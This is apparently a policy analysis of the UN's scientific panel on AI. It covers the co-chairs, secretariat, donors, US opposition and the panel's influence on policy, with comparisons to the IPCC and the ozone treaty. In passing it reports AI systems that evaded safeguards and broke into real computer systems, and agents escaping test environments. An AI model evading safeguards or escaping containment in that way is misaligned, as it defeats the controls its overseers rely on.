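*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, explains that the panel must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines.

They also bring different skills. Bengio can judge a claim about how a model works. Ressa has spent her career on how false information affects society, and she told the General Assembly that her own government had until recently been trying to jail her. That experience is useful on a panel that governments and companies will try to influence. But she isn't an AI researcher, so she is poorly placed to correct Bengio on technical questions, and the other members have to do that.

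Ressa is also a US citizen, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, but the UN lists her only under the Philippines. If it counted both nationalities, the panel would have three American members, one more than its limit. Ressa's company and most of her work are in Manila, so her appointment serves the purpose of the rule on co-chairs. Still, the UN would avoid an easy complaint by explaining how it counts dual nationals.

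Having two co-chairs does not ensure that other bodies will invite both. When the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, Bengio was the only speaker, apart from countries' representatives, from outside the industry. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticises the absence of women and of anyone from the Global South or civil society among the speakers, and points out that the Council could have invited Ressa. The co-chairs could prevent a repeat by agreeing to address UN bodies only together.

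### Bengio at the head of both assessments

There are good reasons to want Bengio in both posts. The UN Panel had only four months to finish its text, and when it first met he had already run the Safety Report for more than two years, so he knew how to get a large group of scientists to finish on time. The UN describes him as the world's most cited computer scientist, and a minister who has never heard of the other members may open a report because his name is on it. Because he knows both projects, he can also stop them from duplicating work.

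The drawback is that one person's judgement affects both of the main assessments that governments receive. Suppose any chair has a one in five chance of misjudging a danger's importance badly enough to skew a report. Two chairs who judged independently would both make that mistake in one case out of 25. If one person chaired both reports, both could be skewed in one case out of five, and a government that compared them would be reassured to find that they agreed. This calculation exaggerates the problem for the UN Panel, where 39 other members can object, but sharing a chair still makes it more likely that both reports are wrong.

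Salvaggio argues that Bengio's concern with existential risk shows in the panel's definition of AI. This is a weak example, because the OECD and the EU use similar definitions. The June briefing offers clearer evidence of Bengio's priorities. Asked which risks people underrate, he said that, in his personal opinion, the world's "collective blind spot" was its failure to consider where the technology might go. He may well be right, but an expert who thought people neglected the harms AI is doing now would lead a panel towards other topics.

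Bengio's institute, Mila, announced that several members of its community had contributed to the preliminary report, but did not say in the announcement's opening what they did. The panel should name anyone who helps either co-chair with drafts.

On 13 October 2026, three weeks after the panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to oversee how developers contain advanced AI systems with hacking skills. The body would set industry-wide standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, refused to sign. TVN24 reports that he thinks the recent incidents came mainly from engineering mistakes, not an existential threat.

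The panel will have to assess this disagreement, and one of its co-chairs has now publicly taken a side. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the panel would quickly become politicised if it made recommendations. A co-chair who makes recommendations in his own name creates the same risk, to a lesser degree. Ressa has tried to keep her roles apart by announcing when she is speaking for herself, as she did at the July press conference. This makes the distinction clear to people in the room, but headline writers will usually leave it out.

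The panel could ask its co-chairs not to sign policy appeals on subjects it is assessing. That would be a loss, because Bengio is an effective advocate and may believe he has a duty to speak, but he could still do so as an ordinary member. Chairing both the UN Panel and the Safety Report was defensible in 2026, when the panel had to start from nothing, but it will be harder to defend once the panel has a staff and a method. The Safety Report would be easier to hand over, because its chair does not have to be elected by forty people.

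### How the United States helped to replace an IPCC chair

A prominent chair is also an obvious target. Robert Watson, a British atmospheric chemist, became chair of the IPCC in 1997 and spoke openly about the need to deal with climate change. In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have him replaced. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and published it in April 2002, shortly before the IPCC elected a chair. The US government supported Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49.

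The memo shows that the company wanted Watson gone, and the US government then did what the company had wanted, but this doesn't prove that the government acted because of the memo. The United States also could not have decided the election alone. Many governments had a separate reason to vote for Pachauri, because the IPCC had never had a chair from a developing country.

The change of chair did not make the IPCC's findings milder. Under the new chair, Pachauri, its 2007 assessment called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal". Hundreds of authors write an IPCC assessment and governments approve the summary, so a new chair can shift the conclusions only a little. A government that replaced the chair of the Safety Report would have much more influence on its conclusions, because that chair chooses the writers and makes the final decisions on the text.

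The panel's own members elect the co-chairs, so states cannot vote out Bengio or Ressa the way the United States helped to vote out Watson as IPCC chair. If one co-chair resigned under pressure, the other would remain. States will have a chance to replace them in February 2029, when all forty members' terms end and the General Assembly appoints the next panel. A government that wanted a co-chair to go could also put pressure on the panel's funders or the organizations that host its staff.

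### A secretariat inside the UN's digital office

The panel's staff work under Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, and his Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Some come from the ITU and UNESCO. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that many states had not wanted to give the job to the digital office and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies that work on AI.

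Oweke attributes governments' distrust of the UN to competition among its agencies. Several have mandates on digital policy that often clash. As donors give less, agencies fight over who is responsible for what. Some lobby governments to take positions that would strengthen their own mandates, and some give advice based on readings of the rules that suit them. Governments therefore wanted the UN to arrange the panel's meetings and travel but stay out of its methods and the content of its reports.

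The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that its secretariat does not direct its scientific work. Ressa told the General Assembly that the people who support the panel have "clear and limited roles", and that the panel strictly limits who may attend its meetings and see its documents.

But the FAQ also lets the secretariat give "substantive support" when the panel asks for it, which goes further than the administrative and logistical help Oweke describes. The experts keep control because the staff have to wait for a request, but experts with so little time must have been tempted to ask for a lot.

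The digital office has its own policy aims, as Tucker and colleagues point out, and may gain or lose from the panel's findings. The most awkward example is the preliminary report's favourable mention of a UN-based platform for talks on AI. There is no evidence that UN staff suggested the passage, but readers would find it easier to trust if the panel had disclosed who drafted it.

Moving the secretariat to a university or a national academy of science would remove the digital office's influence, but the panel would lose easy access to interpreters, meeting rooms and diplomats. It would also depend on the host country. The Safety Report already depends on the UK in this way, since the UK's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat.

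The panel could stay within the UN and still better protect its independence. The co-chairs could choose the head of the secretariat and review that person's work each year. Staff who help the panel should not also work on the Global Dialogue, because the UN has an interest in the outcome of those talks. Each report could also list the passages for which the experts asked for substantive help. These changes would cost little, and the list would take an afternoon to compile.

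### Who pays

The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic group founded by eBay's creator. Tucker and colleagues found no amounts or conditions, and the panel did not separate money from help in kind, so it is unclear how much each donor gave. The UN has a stricter rule for candidates for Secretary-General, who must disclose how they finance their campaigns, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*.

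The donors' identity is embarrassing for a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and companies. Tucker and colleagues remark that three high-income governments and a fund whose wealth comes from technology are paying for it. The donor ties that Ahmed reported in September add to this embarrassment. Yet money for independent work on AI comes from a small group of funders, and few critics work without it. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the article by Tucker and colleagues, disclose that they too have received grants from the Omidyar Network.

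The three donor governments have four nationals on the panel: two Germans, one Japanese and one Spaniard. The other 36 members come from 34 countries that the panel does not name as donors, so the membership gives no sign that donors bought seats. A more realistic worry is that a ministry that dislikes a published finding may stop funding the panel the next year, without needing to give a reason.

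A panel could instead be funded from the UN's regular budget, to which all member states must contribute, but many states pay late or only in part. According to the UN transcript of the July press conference, Guterres said the UN had to return any money left unspent at the end of a budget period, even if it was unspent because states had never paid it. The General Assembly changed this rule on 30 June for a trial period. A panel that relied on the regular budget would still be affected whenever a large contributor withheld its dues. AEI warned in October 2025 that the UN's activities depend heavily on American money and that the US government was reassessing its role in all international organisations.

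Tucker and colleagues propose a pooled fund, in which no donor can tie its money to a particular report. Suppose four donors each give the panel $1 million a year. If one pays for a brief on child safety and withdraws after seeing the draft, the brief loses all its funding. If the four had pooled their contributions, the panel would lose a quarter of its budget and could still publish the brief. With twenty equal donors, one withdrawal would cut the budget by 5%.

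The example also shows that pooling is not enough, because a donor that supplies most of a pooled fund has as much power as one that pays for everything directly. The UN should therefore limit each donor's share. A limit of 10% would need at least ten donors, and the panel has named four, so the UN could start with a limit of one third and lower it as others join. Donors should also commit for three years at a time, the length of the members' terms, so that none can change its funding in response to a single report.

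The panel's most urgent need is to meet in person. Bengio told the General Assembly that the three days in Madrid had been vital, and asked states to keep funding such meetings. Members are unpaid, and AEI warns that the panel may struggle to attract experts from poorer countries, whose universities have little to spare.

Paying all forty members the same fixed allowance would let a university in Kampala or Dhaka hire someone to teach a member's classes. Members would then depend a little on the panel's donors, but they already depend on their employers, which is worse when the employer is a company that the panel assesses.

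### Who voted for the panel, and why the United States did not

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. Less than six months later, it appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). She wanted the UN to concentrate on core tasks such as peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and accused it of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

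The panel cannot regulate anything, so this is wrong as a description, but it makes more sense as a prediction. Governments that accept the same account of the evidence will find it easier to agree on common rules, and those rules would mostly affect American companies. A US administration that wants as little AI regulation as possible therefore has a reason to object early. But objecting is risky, because a panel that looked carefully at the evidence might also find that some fears about those companies' products are exaggerated.

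Ukraine abstained for a much narrower reason. It objected to the Russian member's job at a state-owned bank. Russia, China and the European allies of the United States all voted for the list, but they want different things from the panel. China focuses on capacity-building and also has a general interest in moving talks on AI to the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes. Russia supports the panel but is suspicious of its hosts. VietNamNet's *Liên Hợp Quốc lên phương án ứng phó nguy cơ khuyết ghế* reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, has accused the UN Secretariat under Guterres of favouring Western governments.

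The EU is the panel's most useful supporter because two of the three donor governments are EU members. At the June briefing, its representative promised the co-chairs the EU's support but also asked how the panel keeps its members' employers out of its internal discussions. India's representative made India's support conditional on the panel keeping strictly to its mandate and giving as much attention to the benefits of AI as to the risks.

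A long report on loss of control would therefore please some of the panel's supporters more than others. Many states voted for the panel but few have paid for it, perhaps because voting for a list of names costs a government nothing.

### What the panel loses without the United States

TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States had also declined to back the new edition of the Safety Report, although it had supported the previous one. The Safety Report is not a UN project, so the complaint about the UN's mandate cannot explain this decision.

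American policy on the IPCC changed even more. In February 2025 the US government kept its delegates and NASA's chief scientist, Katherine Calvin, away from an IPCC session in Hangzhou. Calvin co-chairs one of the IPCC's three working groups, and NASA also cancelled the contract for that group's support staff. In January 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop taking part in or funding 31 UN bodies, as far as the law allows, and to withdraw from 35 other organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES.

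Calvin's case shows the risk of relying on a chair's reputation. The IPCC's member governments had elected her and she was well qualified, but she could not attend without her employer's permission. The two Americans on the UN Panel are less likely to be blocked in this way. Euronews identifies them as a professor at the University of Minnesota and a retired professor from the University of Colorado, so neither works for the federal government.

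The UN Panel's list of donors shows no American money, so a lack of US backing reduces its evidence and influence more than its budget. Some of the best published tests of frontier models come from the UK AI Security Institute. While the US government kept American models from the institute, it was also reducing the evidence the panel would have to read a few months later. This effect could last longer than the block, because a tester who misses a model's release may never go back to test it.

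The influence is harder to replace, because the US government has more power over most frontier developers than any other government. If the panel finds that a safeguard does not work, it can require a better one at once. The EU can set conditions for companies that sell in its market, and other states can do much less. American officials may read the report without admitting it, but developers then have little reason to expect its findings to become US law.

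The panel keeps most of its sources of knowledge despite US opposition. American researchers continue to publish regardless of their government's view of the UN, and eleven of the forty members work for American institutions. The brief on the Hugging Face breach is good evidence of this. It used published reports to assess a failure at one of the most important American AI companies seven months after the United States voted against the panel, and it didn't need Washington's approval. Similarly, a group of American universities began nominating IPCC authors after the government stopped.

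Gill has argued that scientists from rival countries worked together even during the Cold War, according to Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026). They did, but the most successful project of that kind, smallpox eradication, had the active support of Washington and Moscow, which provided vaccine and money. The UN Panel can describe a danger without American help, but most measures against it would need American support.

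### The end of Guterres's term

António Guterres has been the panel's most important sponsor. He convened the Advisory Body that proposed it, chose the list of its forty members and presented their first report. The United Nations displays a quotation from him on the panel's homepage. At the launch on 1 July he told governments "Do not wait", then left before the co-chairs spoke, citing "full respect for the Panel's independence" (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)).

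The sponsor's departure was a good gesture, but it came a little late. He had just made a recommendation to the journalists, and the co-chairs then spent much of the press conference explaining to them that the panel makes no recommendations. He could have made his appeal at the Global Dialogue the following week and let the experts present their evidence alone.

His term ends on 31 December 2026, and neither his successor nor that person's view of the panel is known yet. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, which requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The Council held its tenth informal poll on 30 November without a result. According to leaked figures in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), Rebeca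 Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes in favour and 4 against, including two from permanent members.

After the ninth straw poll, the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, told candidates with little support to step aside (Massoud 2026, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*). After the tenth, he mentioned "caretaker or interim options" (Infokava, *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*). The UN Charter does not specify what happens if a term ends before states have agreed on a successor. Diplomats have considered extending Guterres's term temporarily or letting another official act in his place, but both ideas face legal and political obstacles (Báo Gia Lai, *Cuộc đua Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc bế tắc*). Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, still thinks a late compromise is more likely than a vacancy.

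A vacancy in the Secretary-General's office would not close the panel, because the General Assembly created it by resolution. But the panel's secretariat is part of the Secretary-General's administration, and an acting Secretary-General is less likely to defend a small, disputed project when money is short. The timing is also poor, because a new Secretary-General who took office on 1 January would have four months before the panel's first comprehensive report goes to the Global Dialogue in New York. Later that year, states will review the agreement that led to the panel's creation.

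The United States has far more influence over this choice than it had over the panel, because it can veto any candidate in the Security Council but had only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly. Waltz has said that Washington wants someone who can resolve conflicts, and he has asked whether a UN budget three times as large has brought three times as much peace. Candidates need American approval, so they have little reason to praise the UN's work on AI before the vote.

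The other permanent members may not resist this as much as their votes in February suggest. On 19 November the United States, Russia and China issued a joint declaration on UN reform, saying that the organisation should keep to its basic mission of maintaining peace and security. Lovelace had used nearly the same argument against the panel. China and Russia may not mean the same thing by it, and China at least has shown that it wants the UN to work on AI. But a Secretary-General looking for something to cut could cite the declaration.

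The panel can best protect itself by depending less on any one person. Three-year commitments from donors would fund it beyond the change of leadership, and governments that value the reports could publicly tell the new Secretary-General so before the first budget decisions. Governments also have reason to do this early because, unless the rules change, whoever holds the office in early 2029 will draw up the list of candidates for the next panel.

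## Turning advice into decisions

States created the UN Panel less than a year after the Advisory Body proposed one. Governments rarely take up expert advice so quickly. But they may adopt a proposal because it is good, because it requires little of them, or because they had already decided on it. These reasons are hard to tell apart, even when the advice and the decision are both public.

### The Advisory Body's seven recommendations

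António Guterres appointed the Advisory Body's 39 members in October 2023. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and included the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates and OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. Carme Artigas, then a Spanish secretary of state, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, chaired the group.

In December 2023 the members published an interim report with five principles and seven tasks for international institutions, from assessing where AI is heading to holding states and companies to agreed rules. They then invited comments and, by their own account, consulted more than 2,000 people and received over 250 written submissions before publishing *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024. They mainly argued that most countries had no part in making rules for AI. According to Fudan University's *First Report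 of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), 118 countries had not joined any of the influential international processes.

The final report makes seven recommendations.

| Recommendation | What states and the UN did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific panel with a yearly report, quarterly digests and special reports | Created the UN Panel, with a yearly report and optional briefs | Adopted, without the digests |
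| A policy dialogue twice a year | Created the Global Dialogue, once a year for up to two days | Adopted, but less often |
| An exchange to collect and compare AI standards | Asked standards bodies to work together; the ITU and two other bodies later put a database of standards online | Changed |
| A network of training centres for AI skills | Promised partnerships on AI skills, without creating the network in the Global Digital Compact or resolution 79/325 | Reduced to a general promise |
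| A global fund for AI | Asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options; he proposed a fund | Postponed |
| A global framework for AI training data | Asked a UN commission to set up a working group on data governance in general | Changed |
| A small AI office in the UN Secretariat | Turned the technology envoy's office into one for all digital technologies | Changed |

States adopted only the first two proposals, the panel and the Global Dialogue, in roughly the proposed form. Neither required much of governments, since the panel's members are unpaid and the Global Dialogue cannot bind anyone. Governments would have had to pay for the fund, and they instead requested a report on how others might contribute voluntarily. In July 2026, Fudan University still listed how to finance and run the fund among the open questions.

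The panel also threatened nobody's position in the way that an AI office or a standards exchange would have. The UN already had a technology envoy with a staff, and several organisations already set technical standards, but no UN body had the job of assessing the science of AI. Low cost cannot be the whole explanation, because the office and the exchange would also have been cheap.

The dates also make it hard to credit the final report with creating the panel. States adopted the Global Digital Compact three days after the report came out, and the compact's first draft, from April 2024, already contained a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. The interim report came early enough to influence that draft, but in 2018 Canada and France had already proposed an international AI panel modelled on the IPCC. The UN technology envoy's staff supported both the Advisory Body and the talks on the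 compact, so ideas could pass between them in either direction.

The Advisory Body probably made it easier for states to agree on the panel by giving diplomats a detailed proposal from a varied group of people. It seems less likely that states needed the Advisory Body to create a panel at all.

The members wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need to consider an agency with powers to monitor and enforce. The members did not propose one themselves. Two years later, a group of national leaders asked UN members to explore an institution with some of those powers.

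### Researchers' priorities and scientists' red lines

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, lists research problems in three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them after release. It came out of a meeting in Singapore the month before, attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and leading Chinese universities, and staff of government safety institutes. Competitors could agree on the list because each gains if anyone solves the problems.

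The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller meetings of mostly Western and Chinese scientists, who have issued more demanding statements. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, they asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September they called for international emergency plans, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that outsiders can verify. Signatories have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

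No leading developer is known to have promised the one-third share. The red lines appear to have had more effect. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies with risk thresholds in 2023, so at least those two companies did not get the idea from the Beijing statement. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, not yet a member of the UN Panel, presented an appeal at the UN for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The two main declarations that leaders signed in the autumn of 2026 contain no red lines.

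The Singapore list is even harder to connect to later events. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, with about £15 million for research on several of the same problems. But the institute already had its own research agenda, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the list influenced the project. A funder citing the list as its reason for moving money to a problem would be much stronger evidence.

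Several people helped with both efforts, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University. Adding up the signatures on such texts therefore counts some people twice.

### What endorsement measures

The two declarations from the autumn of 2026 show how wording affects who signs. Twenty-two leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) (the Call), published on 21 September. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) came out of a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it.

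| Subject | The Call | The Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Mandatory before release, with sufficient access | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| International body | Explore an institution that sets standards and enables verification | Explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Stopping a model | Nothing specific | Developers build ways to shut down models they control |
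| Test results | Nothing on publication | Publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection |

The Paris text is weaker on testing and institutions. France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed it, although none of them had been among the Call's first signatories. The softer wording may have persuaded them, but leaders also tend to sign a text when they have travelled to a meeting about it, and France was the host. The US Treasury secretary also attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the United States did not sign even the softer text.

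*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement. That is fair, since nobody can penalise a signatory that breaks its word. But in one respect the companies took on more than the leaders had in September, because OpenAI and Anthropic made promises in Paris about their own models. Most of the leaders who signed the Call govern countries without a leading frontier developer, so the testing they demanded would mainly burden companies in the United States and China.

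How much a signature means therefore depends on who signs and what it commits them to. When competing researchers agree that a problem is important, as they did in Singapore, their agreement is some evidence that it is, because they know the subject. A head of government who signs a demand on foreign companies gives up almost nothing, and her signature is little evidence that the demand is a good one. It would mean more if it committed her to pay for testing or pass a law.

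The European Commission shows how little a signature may commit the signatory to. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the Call, which includes a request to explore a new international institution. Less than three weeks later, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report.az. The two positions are compatible, but officials who consider their own law sufficient are unlikely to push hard for a new institution.

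### A test of influence

The effect of an evidence assessment on policy is harder to trace than the effect of a recommendation, because a government can use a finding in many ways or ignore it without rejecting it. Four questions help to judge whether a report influenced a decision.

| Question | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did decision-makers cite it? | The law, resolution or official record names the report | A news story mentions both |
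| Did they rely on it? | A provision uses a figure, definition or finding from the report | General praise for science |
| Did it change the decision? | Drafts or stated positions differ before and after the report | The decision came later |
| Would it have happened anyway? | Earlier drafts, or similar decisions by governments that had not seen the report | A politician's claim that the report was decisive |

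Citations don't always show whether advice influenced a decision. A minister may change her mind after reading a brief and never mention it, while a drafter may cite a report to support a decision her government made months before.

The last question can rarely be answered with certainty, but even a rough probability helps. Suppose a law had a 60% chance of passing without a report and a 75% chance with it. If the report never caused the law to fail, it made the difference in 15 of every 75 cases in which the law passes, or one in five, although legislators might cite it in all 75.

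California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, does well on the first three questions. In 2024 the state's governor vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group of experts for advice, which they delivered in June 2025. The next month the senator behind SB 53 expanded it to include several of their recommendations, and the final law names the group in its opening findings. But the same senator had written the vetoed bill, so California might well have passed some law on frontier AI without the experts.

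### Ozone

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, a group of chemicals that destroy ozone, by 1999. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. New scientific assessments came out before each of the two later decisions.

The protocol requires governments to review their limits at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels. Governments can then vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the result binds every member without ratification of a new treaty. The experts therefore know when governments will need their findings, and the meeting that receives the findings can act on them.

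The best evidence that an assessment changed someone's mind is DuPont's reversal on CFCs. On 4 March 1988 the head of the company, the largest producer of CFCs, told three US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of over 100 scientists led by NASA, reported that ozone had declined over much of the Northern Hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The panel had reanalysed the original measurements rather than only summarising published studies.

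DuPont also had commercial reasons. It had worked on substitutes that it could expect to sell, and American producers preferred one international rule to strict US-only limits. DuPont already had these reasons on 4 March, so they do not explain the timing, but without them it might have resisted the findings for longer.

A second rival explanation is that the treaty's benefits far exceeded its cost. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an official estimate that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. On those figures, the country would have gained even by acting alone. The low cost explains why governments listened to scientists, but officials could not have estimated the benefits without scientists' projections of ozone loss.

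The ozone hole is a weaker explanation for the first agreement. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates in 1987 did not base the treaty on the hole, because scientists had not yet established its cause. The hole probably mattered more from 1988, when the cause was known.

Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit for the later cuts to panels of engineers, many from companies that used CFCs, who told governments which uses of the chemicals could be replaced and how soon. The UN Panel has no equivalent group. It can tell a government that AI agents escape their test environments, but not what it would cost to contain them or how long that would take.

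The assessments very likely sped up the phase-out of CFCs. It is less clear that they helped bring about the 1987 treaty, because the United States and several other governments had already been pressing for limits for years.

### The IPCC's first report

The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. That December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty and cited the report in its resolution. Negotiators relied on the report's account of how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and governments signed the treaty in Rio de Janeiro in 1992.

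It is much less clear that the report changed the decision. A year earlier, the General Assembly had already supported preparations for negotiating a climate treaty. American politicians and journalists had taken up the subject in the hot summer of 1988, and diplomats had the ozone treaty as a model and the Rio summit as a deadline. Governments would probably have negotiated some agreement by 1992 even without the report.

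The assessment also did not settle how strict the treaty would be. European governments wanted binding dates for limiting emissions, but the United States refused, and the final text has none. Both sides had the same report but disagreed about costs. A shared account of the evidence can keep governments from arguing over whether a problem exists, but they may still want different solutions.

### The preliminary report in Geneva

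When Guterres launched the UN Panel's preliminary report, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, *'The science is here': UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment*). The panel makes no recommendations, so governments had to decide what to do with the report.

The Global Dialogue in Geneva was their first chance to do so together. But the panel had released its report on a Wednesday and the meeting opened the following Monday, which left delegates two working days. That is hardly enough time for a ministry to read a long report, let alone agree on a new position, so what governments said in Geneva must mostly reflect what they already thought.

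The General Assembly had not asked participants to decide anything at the Geneva meeting. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs only summarise the discussion, so the meeting produced material for the next session but no binding commitments. Fudan University notes that the UN held it back to back with two other large technology meetings. That made it easier for small delegations to attend, but the panel had to compete with those events for attention.

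For the preliminary report, the answer to the first question is clearly yes, because presenting it was part of the programme. The Geneva meeting provides no evidence on whether the report changed any government's policy.

### The September brief and the Call

The panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach came out on 21 September 2026, the same day as the Call. Guterres welcomed both in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. He highlighted the Call's request that UN members explore a new institution. Beyond welcoming the brief, he only invited outside experts to engage with the panel. He did not ask governments to act on the brief's findings or describe it as the basis for the Call.

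News reports soon connected the two. dpa-AFX covered them in one story and attributed the Call to 22 countries. In fact the 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway
- **Elsewhere in Europe:** Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain and Türkiye
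- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa and North America:** Canada, Kenya and South Africa

A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the statement is not binding and does not create a UN agency or define the capability thresholds at which states should meet.

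The Call does not mention the UN Panel or either of its reports. It refers to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and entered real computer systems, and to warnings from "leading scientists and executives". OpenAI and outside investigators had published the details of the breach in August, so the drafters could have learned of it without the brief.

The initiative also began before the brief came out. On 16 September, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre was in close contact with foreign leaders about AI. He said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that when the Call came out, he said it was a response to concerns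 from people at AI companies.

The panel may still have had some indirect influence. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, cites warnings from researchers and company heads and Guterres's description of uncontrolled AI as an existential threat. Guterres had used that description on 16 September, when he also recommended the panel as a source of evidence. The preliminary report could have shaped his view, or the drafters could have read it themselves. The Call's demand that all regions have access to scientific expertise resembles one of the report's themes, but developing countries had been asking for this long before 2026.

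The Call and the brief also overlap on incident reporting and independent scrutiny. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes both as established practice in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, so the overlap does not show that one text drew on the other. It is most likely a coincidence. The brief was not cited and came too late to start the initiative, and the leaders would almost certainly have gone ahead without it.

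The Call's organisers may even have had a reason not to name the panel. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, told Politico that he would prefer a new body within the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But enikos.gr's *AI* reports that he wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN. Naming the panel might have provoked the same reaction, since the United States had voted against the panel's membership. This is only a guess, because Stubb was talking about the new institution.

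The institution the leaders want would need someone to judge when a model has crossed a threshold. The UN Panel could compare published evidence on where the thresholds should be, but it could not test the models. The leaders did not say which of these jobs the panel should do, so states will have to decide later.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, criticises the whole approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that governments have lost control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws against hacking instead. He has a good point about crimes such as breaking into another company's systems, which prosecutors can start pursuing without a scientific panel. But countries without frontier developers have little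 power to prosecute those companies, so they have more to gain from an international agreement.

### Paris and the search for later effects

The Paris Declaration is a useful second case because it names the earlier efforts it builds on: a G7 process, the companies' promises in Seoul, a G7 meeting on AI in June, the Security Council's meeting of 23 September and the Call. It mentions neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report. The Call thus passed the first question within seven weeks, while two much longer reports on the evidence did not.

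Again, some influence may have come through people instead of documents. Bengio had spoken at the Security Council's meeting, and he and UN representatives took part in Paris. The declaration lists loss of control, a subject he has campaigned on for years, among the risks to evaluate. But even if he persuaded the drafters, that influence was not necessarily the panel's, since he would probably have been invited without the panel.

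The panel could gain more from the declaration than it contributed to it. If the signatories publish their test results in a common format, as they promised, the experts will have better evidence to compare in later reports.

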